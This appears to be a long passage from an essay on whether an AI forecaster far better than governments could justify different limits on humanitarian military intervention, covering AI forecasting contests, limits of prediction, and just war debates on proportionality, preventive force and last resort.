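A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26 the difference is about 0.3%, and with a p-value of 0.935 it could easily be chance. Pros still take the top four places when everyone is ranked individually. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten, so this result applies to the best systems and not to AI systems in general.

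On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to the public, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a Texan named Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four startups with more than $15 million of funding between them. But the people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of those AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. A year earlier he thought AI systems couldn't compete with the best people, but he has since changed his mind.

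### Will AI pull ahead?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think chance makes some error in these forecasts unavoidable, and that good human forecasters are already close to the minimum.

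Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, meaning that no obtainable evidence would justify a more extreme figure. A forecaster who says 70% will get an average Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 60% will get 0.22. Knowing the exact chance therefore improves the score by only 0.01 compared with an estimate that is ten percentage points off.

The prediction has held so far. The evidence from both ForecastBench and Metaculus is consistent with a tie between AI and human forecasters, though neither contest is purely geopolitical. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation also leads us to expect parity, if AI systems improve quickly until they reach the human level and then slow down because little remains to be learned. However, the bots gained almost 20 points on the Pros in about a year, and if they keep improving at close to that rate, they will soon refute the prediction. Cassi's system and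 the superforecasters also seem to have slightly beaten the market, so market prices, at least, are not as accurate as forecasts can be.

An error floor just below that of the best human forecasters would be less of an obstacle for a humanitarian intervener than it sounds, because the relevant comparison is with governments. The officials in Friedman's survey did worse than someone who answered 50% every time. They answered different questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but an AI that only matched the superforecasters could still forecast much better than many cabinets. Small gains in the Brier score can also be decisive, because moving a forecast from 60% to 70% crosses the 62.5% threshold in the worked example.

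### From tournament questions to a rescue

Three-quarters of a good record on ForecastBench could come from questions that are nothing like an intervener's. In half of the market questions, the price is already within five points of 0% or 100%, so traders consider the outcome nearly certain. An intervener has to forecast cases that have no exact precedent and on which informed people disagree.

Part of the difficulty is how far ahead an intervener must forecast. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, whereas Iraq's worst losses came in the years after Baghdad fell. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. That is still less than a year. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still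 forecast better than AI over periods of years, although AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

Mass killing is also rare, which makes warnings unreliable even when the forecaster is good. Suppose it begins in 10 out of every 1,000 country-years, and a warning system catches 8 of the 10 but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 990. It will issue about 58 warnings, of which only 8, or 14%, will be right. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.5%, it will issue about 13 warnings, and 62% will be right. The intervention commission allowed force against killing that is only "apprehended". The system with the 5% rate would have to cut its false alarms to about a sixth of their original number before its warning of such killing was more likely right than wrong.

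ViEWS, a conflict early-warning project based in Sweden and Norway, held a competition to predict how the number of deaths in fighting involving states would change across Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. On one of the main scores, which rewarded getting both the size and the direction of the change right, a forecast of no change anywhere beat every model that researchers had submitted. The statistician Johannes Bracher and colleagues, in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023), traced this partly to the score itself, which gives forecasters a reason to predict smaller changes than they expect. The models still had some value, and the organisers found that combining them gave better predictions than the average model did alone. Still, it is hard to beat the assumption that next month will look like this month, and an intervener mainly needs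 to predict when that assumption will be wrong.

The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call outbreaks in previously peaceful countries the hard problem of conflict prediction. Recent violence is a strong sign of more to come, but forecasters don't have that sign in a country that has been at peace. In a later challenge, ViEWS asked forecasters to give a probability for each possible number of deaths, which a proportionality calculation also needs, because a single best guess doesn't show the small chance of a catastrophe.

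None of these competitions included questions about what would happen if someone sent troops. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The staff expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

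Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead an intervener. Outsiders tend to intervene in the worst crises, so a decision by NATO to intervene is a sign of how bad the situation is. A forecaster could therefore correctly say that many civilians will probably die if NATO intervenes, even though the intervention would save lives. The intervener needs to know what its troops would change. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company tries to estimate this by having its system work through many combinations of circumstances, but there are no studies of how well this works, and forecasts of what would have happened under the option not chosen are especially hard to score.

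### How errors grow

A forecaster much better than any of today's might overcome all these problems. Other limits come from the world itself, and more intelligence may not remove them.

Weather is the classic case. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that tiny differences in the starting state of a simple model of the atmosphere grew until two forecasts had nothing in common. In a system like this, which mathematicians call chaotic, small errors grow roughly exponentially. If the error starts at e₀ and doubles every d days, it reaches a size L, at which the forecast is useless, after

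T = d × log₂(L / e₀) days.

Suppose that forecast errors double every two days and the initial error is 1% of the size that makes a forecast useless. The forecast then lasts about 13 days. If better instruments make the initial error ten times smaller, it lasts about 20 days, and if they make it 10,000 times smaller, about 40 days. Each tenfold improvement in measurement adds only about 6.6 days. Real weather is probably harder to predict than this calculation suggests, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could set a limit that no improvement in measurement would remove. In practice, weather forecasts become no better than chance at about 15 days.

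Nobody knows whether wars are chaotic in this sense, or how fast errors in forecasting them would double. If uncertainty about a militia's strength and plans doubled every month, a forecaster that began with a tenth as much uncertainty would get about 3.3 more months of useful foresight. That could cover a short rescue but only a small part of the occupation that followed.

In chaotic systems, averages stay predictable for longer than details. We can forecast that next July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't forecast whether it will rain there on a given day. An intervener needs to know the chance that the killing will stop and the expected number of deaths. It might be able to forecast these much further ahead than details such as which village the militia will reach on a given day. Such forecasts work best when the total is made up of many small events that even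 out, and badly when one event decides the total, such as the militia's patron sending in its own army. When such an event is too far ahead to predict, even a perfect reasoner can only give the average for similar cases, as forecaster A did by saying 40% for all twenty crises.

### People who react to forecasts

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about a militia may change the outcome it predicts, because the militia can hear it and respond. Suppose a rescue has a 90% chance of success if the AI keeps its forecast secret. If the AI announces a forecast p, the militia believes it and prepares, which lowers the true chance to 0.9 − 0.5p. Announcing 90% would then lower the chance to 45%. Only an announcement of 60% would be accurate, because p = 0.9 − 0.5p only when p = 0.6.

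In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast of this kind exists whenever the response to it is continuous. So reactions to a forecast do not by themselves make prediction impossible, but they do change the chance of success. In this case, at a harm weight of 2, the rescue is proportionate if the AI keeps its forecast secret and disproportionate if it publishes an accurate one, since 60% is just below the threshold.

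In other cases, any of several forecasts would be accurate if the AI gave it. Suppose the villagers' own fighters will join the rescue only if they expect it to work. If the AI forecasts a 20% chance of success, they stay at home and the chance is 20%. If it forecasts 80%, they turn out and the chance is 80%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy can't guide the AI's choice between them, and that choice would determine the chance of success instead of predicting it.

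An opponent who tries to be unpredictable limits forecasting more firmly. Suppose a commander can attack either of two villages, knows what the AI will forecast, and always picks the village it rates less likely. Any forecast other than 50–50 will favor the wrong village. If he tosses a coin instead, nobody can do better than 50–50, however well they know him. In practice, few commanders could predict the AI's forecast or hide every clue to their plans, so a very good forecaster would usually do better than 50–50. The limit would matter most against an opponent with a similar AI.

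### Very long-run effects

Every intervention also has consequences that last for centuries. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman and could not have known she was a distant ancestor of Hitler. A rescue that saves 8,000 people changes who meets and has children, and so the identity of nearly everyone later born in the region.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argues that effects like these needn't worry us. We have no more reason to expect a future tyrant if the woman lives than if she dies, so the unforeseeable effects cancel when we calculate the expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. She is more worried about complex cluelessness, where we do have reasons to expect important long-run effects in each direction but can't tell how strong those reasons are.

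A rescue may deter later massacres by showing governments that outsiders will respond. It may also encourage weak armed groups to provoke massacres in the hope of being rescued. If it raised the chance of a later regional war by a tenth of a percentage point, and that war would kill 10 million people, it would add 10,000 expected deaths. That is more than the 7,200 lives the rescue would save on average at a 90% chance of success. If it lowered the chance by the same amount, the expected benefit would more than double. An effect this small could change whether the rescue is proportionate, but nobody could measure it from past cases. If the chance of such a war were normally 5%, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 750,000 comparable crises with a rescue and as many without.

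A much better forecaster could make some progress here, for instance by working out how armed groups respond to the hope of rescue. In the far future, where there is no evidence, the problem becomes simple cluelessness again and the effects cancel. In the decades between, the AI would have some evidence but perhaps not enough to tell whether the total effect was good or bad. If it could narrow the change in the risk of war only to between −0.1 and +0.1 points, the calculation would not settle whether the rescue was proportionate, and quoting one exact figure would hide that.

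### Will, luck and the meaning of success

*AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) makes the most direct case against relying on machines for these forecasts. Neil Renic, a lecturer in military ethics at the University of New South Wales, accepts that states have a dismal record of judging their prospects, and that AI systems could collect more evidence and would not be driven by revenge or groupthink. But he thinks the idea that they could determine whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success is mostly an illusion.

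One of his reasons is that will, morale and luck help decide wars and are hard to express as a percentage. An AI that focused on what it could count, such as tanks and budgets, would repeat the American mistake in Vietnam, where officials relied on body counts and underestimated their enemies' staying power.

The point about luck doesn't apply to a forecaster that gives probabilities. If bad luck causes three rescues in ten to fail, a calibrated forecaster will put the chance of success at 70%. The will to fight is harder to judge, as the forecasts of Kyiv's fall showed, but there is evidence of it in recruitment, desertion, what people say to each other and how they behaved under earlier attacks. A forecaster doesn't need a number for morale if it can learn how such evidence relates to what armies do. Renic may be right that no system will learn this well, since wars are few and each is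 unusual. That is a reason to doubt that a far better forecaster will ever exist, and contest results don't remove that doubt, because the contests include few questions of this kind. But it doesn't show that such a forecaster, if it existed, would be unable to assess the odds.

Renic also argues that there is no universal scale of success, so patterns from one war may be irrelevant to the next. Ukraine could succeed by retaking Crimea, by recovering everything it has lost since 2022 or just by surviving as an independent state. In Libya in 2011, nobody doubted that NATO would defeat Gaddafi's forces. He thinks an AI would have confirmed this, although the country then fell apart and slave markets appeared on its coast.

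Whether the regime would fall and whether Libya would have a single working government five years later are different questions, and a forecaster can answer each of them. To use made-up figures, it might have given the first a 99% chance and the second a 30% chance. Outcomes such as deaths, expulsions and famine also mean much the same in every war, so the forecaster can apply what it learns about them in one war to another. However well it predicts, though, it can't tell NATO which outcome ought to count as success.

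Renic's deeper worry is that leaders will treat the decision to fight as an engineering problem and lose the habit of thinking about what a just peace would be and how much should be sacrificed for it. He cites reports that Israeli personnel using Lavender, an AI system that picked out targets, sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. Going to war is a different kind of decision, and a cabinet has more time to make it. Still, somebody has to think to ask about Libya five years after the intervention before any forecaster can answer, and Good Judgment found in trials that AI systems were poor at turning complicated political problems into clear questions.

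This objection applies even if the machine is accurate. The better an AI's record, the more reasonable it is for a busy cabinet to accept its figure, and the easier it is to accept the definition of success that came with it. Renic wants governments to keep these decisions somewhat slow on purpose so that people have time to argue. If the AI is itself the intervener, there may be no cabinet to slow down, and people will have to argue about the purpose of the rescue somewhere else.

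## The case that better foresight loosens the limits

If a forecaster far better than any government existed, and people had good reason to trust it, there would be three main arguments for letting it intervene where a state may not. It could pick out the rescues that will work, it would need a smaller safety margin, and it could foresee massacres early enough to prevent them.

### Picking out the rescues that will work

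A government might face ten crises that all look to it like the worked example, with a harm weight of 2. In each, a successful rescue saves 8,000 villagers and kills 1,000 civilians, while a failed one kills 5,000 and saves nobody. Half of such rescues succeed, but the government can't tell in advance which will. For each crisis it compares an expected 4,000 people saved with an expected 3,000 deaths, which the harm weight doubles to 6,000, so it must stay out of all ten.

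A perfect forecaster knows which five rescues will succeed. In each of those it compares 8,000 people saved with 1,000 deaths, which count as 2,000, so it may carry them out. We can state the argument like this:

1. A rescue is proportionate if, on the intervener's evidence, the expected lives saved outweigh the expected deaths, after multiplying those deaths by the harm weight.
2. A much better forecaster has evidence that separates the rescues that will succeed from those that will fail.
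3. So it may carry out some rescues that a government must refuse.

Objectivists would reject the first premise. They would say that the five successful rescues were permissible for the government too, even though it could not have known which five would succeed.

The second premise is true only if something visible in advance separates the successes from the failures. If each rescue depends on an unpredictable storm, even the best forecaster can only give all ten a 50% chance, and like the government it must stay out. Some of the forecasts also have to be above the 62.5% threshold. A forecaster that gives five of the rescues an 80% chance and the others 20% may carry out the first five. One that gives them 60% and 40% knows more than the government but still has to refuse every rescue.

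By the same reasoning, better foresight can also take permissions away. Suppose that 70% of such rescues succeed. The government now compares an expected 5,600 people saved with 2,200 deaths, which count as 4,400, so it may intervene in all ten crises. The perfect forecaster knows which three rescues will fail and must refuse those.

| Share of rescues that succeed | Intervener | Rescues it may carry out | People saved | Deaths caused |
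|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Government | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | Perfect forecaster | 5 | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| 70% | Government | 10 | 56,000 | 22,000 |
| 70% | Perfect forecaster | 7 | 56,000 | 7,000 |

So sorting changes verdicts in both directions without changing the test. The forecaster has more freedom to intervene than a careful government when the average rescue falls below the threshold, and less when the average is above it.

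Counting each death twice, its foresight is worth an average of 3,000 lives per crisis in both cases, either by adding rescues that work or by preventing ones that don't. The value is highest, at 3,750 lives, when the average chance is 62.5%, because the government is then least sure whether to act.

Real governments may be less careful than this one. If a government believes that 70% of its rescues succeed when only half do, it will launch all ten, saving 40,000 people and causing 30,000 deaths. The forecaster would intervene half as often and save just as many people. So if states usually overestimate their chances, sorting would reduce the number of interventions, although it would permit more than a government with accurate averages could justify.

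### The shrinking safety margin

Another argument holds that the threshold itself should be lower for a better forecaster. It relies on the reading of "reasonable" that includes a margin for error:

1. A government should demand a higher estimate than the break-even chance, because its estimates are often wrong.
2. The size of this margin should depend on the size of the errors.
3. A better forecaster makes smaller errors.
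4. So it may act on a lower estimate than a government may.

The margin can be smaller when the staff's estimates are more accurate. Suppose that the rescues officials propose have true chances of success that average 50% and typically vary by 10 points either way, and that the staff's estimates typically miss the true chance by 10 points too. If the staff estimate 75%, they are probably too high. If both the true chances and the errors follow a bell curve, the best guess at the true chance is 62.5%, halfway between the average and the estimate. A government that requires a 62.5% chance should therefore insist on an estimate of 75%. If the typical error is only 5 points, the best guess lies four-fifths of the way from the average to the estimate, so an estimate of about 66% is enough.

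| Typical error | Estimate needed if proposed rescues average 50% | Estimate needed if they average 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 75% | 55% |
| 5 points | about 66% | about 61% |
| 2 points | 63% | about 62% |
| None | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The last column is a problem for the first premise. If most proposed rescues are good ones, a low estimate is probably too low, and the government may act on an estimate of only 55%. A more accurate forecaster would need a higher estimate before acting. So error justifies a margin against intervening only when most proposals fall short of the threshold or when the staff tend to be too optimistic.

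The best guess at the true chance must reach 62.5% in every row, so a forecaster that can drop this kind of margin still meets the same standard.

A margin may also guard against bias and abuse. The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty said that its purpose was not to "license aggression with fine words" or to give strong states new rationales for doubtful strategic designs. It expected people to produce competing "facts" about a crisis, often to mislead. Accurate forecasts don't prevent this, because a leader who wants the mines in a border province can learn from a perfect forecaster that a rescue there has a 40% chance of success and still announce 70%.

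Other people can't see that the imagined intervener means well, and a rule that gives more freedom to good forecasters would apply to anyone who claimed to be one. McMahan argues similarly in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that even if philosophers found exactly the right conditions for attacking first, states would regularly misapply them, because most citizens of most countries believe that the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are just.

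Requiring evidence that others can examine would do more to stop abuse than requiring a higher chance of success. A dishonest government could claim 95% as easily as 70%. If the rule required 75% and an honest forecaster put a rescue at 70%, refusing would lose an expected 3,400 lives, the 5,600 saved minus the 2,200 killed. The safeguards that the Commission suggested for checking motives would also do more than a higher threshold. These are acting with other states and asking whether the victims and the countries of the region support the operation. None of these protections becomes less necessary when the intervener forecasts better.

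### Acting before the killing starts

Better foresight could also justify acting sooner. Paragraph 4.21 of the Commission's report allows force as an anticipatory measure, in response to "clear evidence of likely large scale killing". Otherwise, it argues, outsiders would have to wait until a genocide began before they could stop it. Paragraph 4.18 is a little stricter, because it requires harm that is under way or "imminently likely". The argument for earlier action starts from this permission:

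1. It can be right to use force to prevent a massacre that hasn't begun.
2. States may not act long before a massacre only because they can't be sure enough that it will happen.
3. A much better forecaster could be sure much earlier.
4. So it may act much earlier.

Suppose that the militia has not attacked anyone yet. An intervener could seize its weapons depots now, which would kill 500 civilians and be certain to prevent the massacre, if one is coming. Or it could wait and launch the usual rescue if the killing begins, with a 90% chance of success. Without any intervention, the massacre would kill 8,000 people. Let q be the chance that it will happen. With a harm weight of 2, the expected benefit of each choice, after subtracting the weighted deaths, is:

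- acting now: 8,000q − 1,000
- waiting: (7,200 − 2,800)q = 4,400q

Acting now is better than never acting if q is above 12.5%, but it is better than waiting only if q is above about 28%. Last resort requires the comparison with waiting, so the higher threshold applies. Of the two warning systems for mass killing discussed earlier, one was right in 14% of its warnings and the other in 62%. Under the same rules and with the same harm weight, an intervener that relied on the first should wait, while one that relied on the second may act now.

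About five of every 13 warnings from the better system are false. An intervener that acted on all 13 would prevent eight massacres, but it would also kill 2,500 civilians in response to the false warnings. "Likely" in paragraph 4.21 presumably means a chance above 50%, so the Commission would refuse a warning at 40%, which is high enough under this calculation.

The international lawyers Deeks, Lubell and Murray expect states to use machine learning for calculations of this kind. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2018), they write that a state that fears an attack would want to estimate the damage it will suffer if it doesn't strike first, the damage it will cause if it strikes unnecessarily, and the damage its enemy will inflict in return. Health services routinely weigh false alarms against missed cases, and Deeks and colleagues doubt that senior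 officials do this as carefully before a war. They are also unsure whether there is enough accurate historical data to train a system.

### Is imminence only a matter of evidence?

The second premise, that only uncertainty stops states from acting early, has a good deal of support. McMahan distinguishes pre-emptive force, used against an imminent attack, from preventive force, used against a more distant one. He points out that all defence is against future harm, since nobody can defend themselves against harm they have already suffered. Even an attack in progress isn't certain to hurt its victim, because the attacker may be incompetent, repent or collapse with a kidney stone. An imminent attack is usually, but not necessarily, more probable than a distant one.

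McMahan imagines that an illness will paralyse you in a week and that your old enemy plans to kill you then. You have read the plan in his diary, but he has convinced the police that you're delusional, and you can't leave the only hospital that can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill the enemy now if there is no other way to survive, even though the attack is a week away.

In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (Georgetown Journal of International Law, 2022), Grimal and Pollard apply this kind of reasoning to machines. They propose that the law should let an advanced AI in a robot's body authorise force against grave threats that are not imminent. Existing law allows self-defence against an armed attack and, on a common but disputed view, against an imminent one. Force against a distant threat can hardly be a last resort, because there is so much time to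 try something else. In one of their examples, a system in 2021 considers a threat that may not materialise until 2029. If the system could calculate every move and countermove until then, as a chess engine does, it could establish that only force would work, so force would already be a last resort in 2021.

Under Grimal and Pollard's proposal, the threat must be credible and must break the UN Charter's ban on threatening force. The system may aim only at military targets, may not cause excessive civilian harm, and must account for what happens after the fighting, including whether people can rebuild essential infrastructure. Much of their article concerns propaganda meant to destabilise a hostile state, but they also consider direct force. They suggest the same reasoning could apply to humanitarian intervention when politics prevents the Security Council from acting. They admit AI is still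 some way from the reliability their proposal needs.

Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, objects that they mistake statistical probability for certainty. Chess has few pieces and strict rules, whereas a real conflict has an infinite number of variables. Leaders can use AI to see several possible futures, but not to know with enough certainty which one will happen. Roscini also argues that even a certain prediction of war wouldn't be enough, because the state would still have to show that no peaceful means of preventing it were reasonably available. This is harder to show when the attack is further away.

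The point about certainty matters less if the intervener uses probabilities. In the depot example, a 62% chance of a massacre was enough. Roscini's point about time is more damaging. An intervener that expects a massacre in eight years can usually wait for seven of them, try diplomacy, and see whether its forecast changes. Early force makes sense only if waiting would close off the opportunity to act, and foresight can reveal such a deadline but can't create one. McMahan's example is Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Israel believed that the reactor would soon be active, after which bombing it would release a catastrophic amount of radioactive material.

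Roscini also warns that people can deceive an AI with faked evidence of an attack. This would be a particular danger for a rescuer that acted early, because a rebel group that wanted foreign troops would find it easier to fake plans for a massacre than the massacre itself.

### What if everyone followed the rule?

The philosopher David Luban (2016), in an article first published in 2004, gives a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on the accuracy of any single forecast. He judges rules by what would happen if states generally followed them. He thinks the ban on striking first is justified because it prevents wars, and much less because it protects state sovereignty. Luban argues that a general permission to attack distant threats would make wars too frequent and too routine, but he accepts a narrower permission to attack rogue states that pose serious threats. That permission excludes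 threats to a country's rising standard of living, and threats whose gravity has nothing to do with the target's deliberate actions.

Dipert (2021) reports that game-theory simulations contradict the view that allowing preventive war would lead to more wars. Posner and Sykes (2005), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, model the decision to use force against rogue states and conclude that widening the exception for self-defence may be right under certain conditions. Such results depend on the models' assumptions, including how often states misjudge one another, and the officials in Friedman's survey would misjudge one another often.

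A defender of the AI could reply that Luban's argument concerns a rule for all states, whereas a rule for proven forecasters would apply to very few interveners. That would be a good reply if there were an agreed way to decide who qualified, or at least a review of every early attack afterwards. Without either, each government would certify its own forecaster. Governments that feared an early attack might also arm themselves sooner or hide their weapons, which would make wars more likely even if the AI never misjudged a threat.

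### People who have not yet done anything

The second premise faces a deeper objection, because preventive force harms people who haven't attacked anyone. McMahan imagines a rare combination of genes that makes a person more than 99% likely to become a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. Doctors find it in a five-year-old boy who torments animals but has committed no crime. McMahan thinks it might be permissible to keep him away from other people for life, as we quarantine someone with a dangerous disease. But this would still wrong the boy, because he has done nothing to lose his rights and an accurate prediction isn't enough to make someone liable to harm. Society would owe him compensation.

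The enemy with the diary is different because he has planned a murder. McMahan thinks that people can become liable to preventive force by committing an earlier offence that creates the danger, by planning an attack, or even by intending to carry one out. He says that a device that infallibly detected intentions would profoundly change the moral and legal status of preventive defence. So a very good forecaster might loosen this limit if it could detect what people intend.

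The kind of evidence a forecast uses matters. An AI might predict a massacre with 95% confidence from food prices, election dates and the history of similar countries. That forecast, like the boy's genes, identifies no one who has done anything wrong. An intercepted order to draw up lists of victims might support only 70% confidence, but it would show that particular commanders had made themselves liable.

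Even then, McMahan notes, a preventive war mostly kills ordinary soldiers rather than their commanders. These soldiers may not know an attack is planned, and may have left the army by the time it would happen. He finds it plausible that volunteers share some responsibility once their leaders start planning an unjust attack, but conscripts share very little. He concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but hardly ever is in practice.

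The depot example left out the militia's dead, as the original worked example did, because people who are attacking villagers are liable to defensive force. But most militia members are not liable before an attack. Suppose that seizing the depots would also kill 1,000 recruits who have planned nothing. If their deaths count double, the total weighted harm rises from 1,000 to 3,000, and acting now is better than waiting only if the chance of a massacre is above about 83%. The 62% chance given by the better warning system would no longer justify seizing the depots. The intervener would also be killing the recruits intentionally, which most theorists consider worse than killing bystanders as a side effect. If each recruit's death counted four times as much, the weighted harm would be 5,000, and waiting would be better even if the massacre were certain.

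## The case that better foresight tightens the limits

An intervener that sees a massacre coming years ahead can seize depots, wait, or try to prevent the massacre without killing anyone. If it could nearly always find a nonlethal way to prevent such massacres, better foresight would leave it less free to use force than a state is.

### Peaceful alternatives

*The Last of Last Resort* (Aloyo 2014) argues that, on the most plausible version of last resort, an intervener must first exhaust the peaceful options that have a reasonable chance of achieving the just cause. How many it can try depends partly on how much warning it has. Suppose a government learns of a massacre a month in advance and has time for one measure, such as sanctions on the militia's patron, with a 40% chance of preventing it. In 60% of such cases, the government will still have to choose between fighting and standing by.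 An AI that learns of the massacre four years in advance can also try a land settlement, payments to fighters who disarm, and foreign monitors. If each measure independently has a 40% chance of success, all four will fail only 13% of the time.

But the failures may well be connected. Perhaps half of all militias respond to pressure, so that each measure works on them 80% of the time, and the other half respond to nothing. A single measure still works 40% of the time overall, but all four now fail about 50% of the time. A good forecaster might also recognise in advance which militias respond to nothing. Peaceful measures against them would have no reasonable chance of success, and the AI would not have to spend years trying them before force counted as a last resort.

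The last-resort condition can rule out force even when force is more likely to work than the alternative. McMahan points out that a defensive act may be unnecessary if an alternative is slightly less likely to succeed but would do much less harm to bystanders. In the worked example, a rescue with a 90% chance of success is worth 4,400 lives at a harm weight of 2. A peaceful measure that kills nobody is worth 8,000 lives times its chance of working, so it is the better choice if that chance is above 55%.

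An intervener can often try the peaceful measure first and keep the rescue in reserve. When the measure works, it saves 3,600 more lives than the rescue would, so even with a 20% chance of success it is worth trying if the delay from a failed attempt would cause fewer than 900 additional deaths. At 900, the expected gain and loss are equal, because 20% of 3,600 and 80% of 900 are both 720.

Years before a massacre, a failed attempt does almost no harm, so the AI should try any peaceful measure with a real chance of working. Once the killing starts, delay can lead to more deaths than any measure could prevent. In Rwanda in 1994, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention*, nearly a million people died in less than three months, or more than 10,000 a day. At that rate, all 8,000 villagers would die within a day.

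Early warning therefore makes last resort more demanding in practice, but the same rule would bind a state with the same warning. The argument also assumes that the AI can use the extra time. Sanctions and monitors depend on other governments, which may not believe a warning about a massacre four years away. If they refuse to help, the AI has fewer peaceful options than the early warning would otherwise give it.

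### Opportunity costs

Last resort normally compares force with other ways of stopping the same massacre. Some philosophers would also compare it with saving other people. Oberman (2017), in *War and poverty*, notes that the most cost-effective poverty programmes can save a life for $3,000 to $4,000, while the United States alone spent $1.1 billion on the 2011 intervention in Libya. At $4,000 a life, that money could have saved 275,000 people. At the same rate, $17.6 million spent on poverty programmes would do as much good as the rescue in the worked example, and sending 5,000 troops would almost certainly cost more.

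Oberman imagines a state that could recover a worthless strip of territory in a long war that would kill 1,000 of its citizens, which would be disproportionate. Its ministers suggest buying new equipment to win quickly with few casualties, but this would use up the money for importing food, and a million people would starve. If 1,000 deaths are too many, so are a million, even though the war itself would kill hardly anyone. But Oberman doesn't think that states must always do the most good they can. A rich state that fights for its territory doesn't have to count the televisions it could have bought for everyone in the world, because it had no duty to buy them.

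Oberman thinks deaths from poverty count against a war only if the state has a duty to relieve poverty and the war stops it from doing so. He thinks this can happen in humanitarian wars even if the duty is modest, because governments may force taxpayers to make only limited sacrifices for others, and a rescue abroad uses up some of what they may demand. The deaths may still count even if most citizens are happy to pay for the rescue. Someone escaping a fire may leave empty-handed if carrying anything would risk his life, but if he accepts the risk, he may not carry out a parrot and leave a baby. Similarly, citizens who are willing to pay for a rescue may have a duty to spend the money where it does more good.

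Oberman also thinks that relieving poverty can be an alternative to war under the last resort condition. In his view, an outsider with no special tie to the villagers under attack has little reason to care whether it saves people from a militia or from hunger, so it should describe its aim as protecting the lives and basic wellbeing of a certain number of people. Relieving poverty would not be an alternative if the aim were to protect particular villagers from a particular militia.

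McMahan disagrees, and thinks that proportionality and necessity both leave these costs out, but that a war can meet both conditions and still be wrong. If a state could use its resources either to save 10,000 people by fighting or to save 100,000 by eradicating a disease, it arguably must eradicate the disease. He would add a new principle to just war theory to cover such cases, but not to the law. He thinks that holding states liable for a war because they could have done more good elsewhere would be futile and even counterproductive.

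Many just war theorists find the poverty objection too restrictive. Hurka rejected the idea that the 1991 Gulf War would have been disproportionate if the money could have done more good as aid to Africa. James Pattison goes much further than Oberman and thinks that opportunity costs would rule out war in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances if governments were free to spend the money elsewhere. But governments often lack that freedom. When a parliament would pay for a war but not for mosquito nets, its leaders can only choose between the war and doing nothing, and Pattison accepts that the war may then be right. An AI could make the same defence if a government had lent it troops for a single mission, but not if it controlled its own budget.

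Opportunity costs don't have much to do with foresight, because governments already know that some health programmes save lives cheaply. A better forecaster couldn't use uncertainty about which programmes work as an excuse, but it might also find cheaper ways to rescue people. If it knew which bridge the militia would cross, it might stop the massacre with 50 soldiers for less than $17.6 million, and the poverty objection would be much weaker.

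### Harms the intervener knows about

Suppose that bombing the militia's headquarters will also wreck a waterworks, and that 2,500 people will die of cholera over the following year. A government's staff cannot foresee these deaths. They give the rescue a 90% chance of success, which makes it easily proportionate at a harm weight of 2, so the government may go ahead. The AI agrees about everything else but foresees the cholera, so it expects 3,900 deaths instead of 1,400. At the same harm weight, these count as 7,800, more than the 7,200 people the rescue is expected to save, so the AI must refuse.

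The law of negligence also demands more of people who know more. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* quotes the general rule from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Under that rule, courts should mainly consider how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. Section 12 of the *Restatement* covers people with special knowledge and skills. As *A Review of the Superior Knowledge Rule in Wisconsin* explains, skills or knowledge beyond those of most people are among the circumstances that decide whether a person was reasonably careful.

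Judges disagree about how far this rule extends. In a 2015 case (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2015), Justice Shirley Abrahamson concluded that the driver of a semi-trailer truck has skill and knowledge that an ordinary driver lacks. Chief Justice Pat Roggensack would have limited the rule to people acting in settings that require special skills, as a pharmacist does. An AI deciding whether to send troops would fall under either version, because making that decision well requires forecasting.

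The law of war has a comparable standard for attacks, the "reasonable military commander". Dorsey (2025) explains in *Proportionality under Pressure* that an attack is compared with what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions, judging in good faith on the information known at the time. If we applied this standard to the decision to intervene, the cholera deaths would count against the AI because it knew about them, while the government's staff would have acted reasonably.

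In *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, Chapa (2024) argues that military institutions must improve their commanders' predictions wherever they can. He imagines a commander who has good evidence that plan A will kill ten civilians and plan B a hundred, but the reverse is true. Choosing A is permissible on the evidence, but it kills ninety more people than B would have. Chapa thinks we shouldn't simply regret such cases, since the institution can often give its commanders better evidence beforehand.

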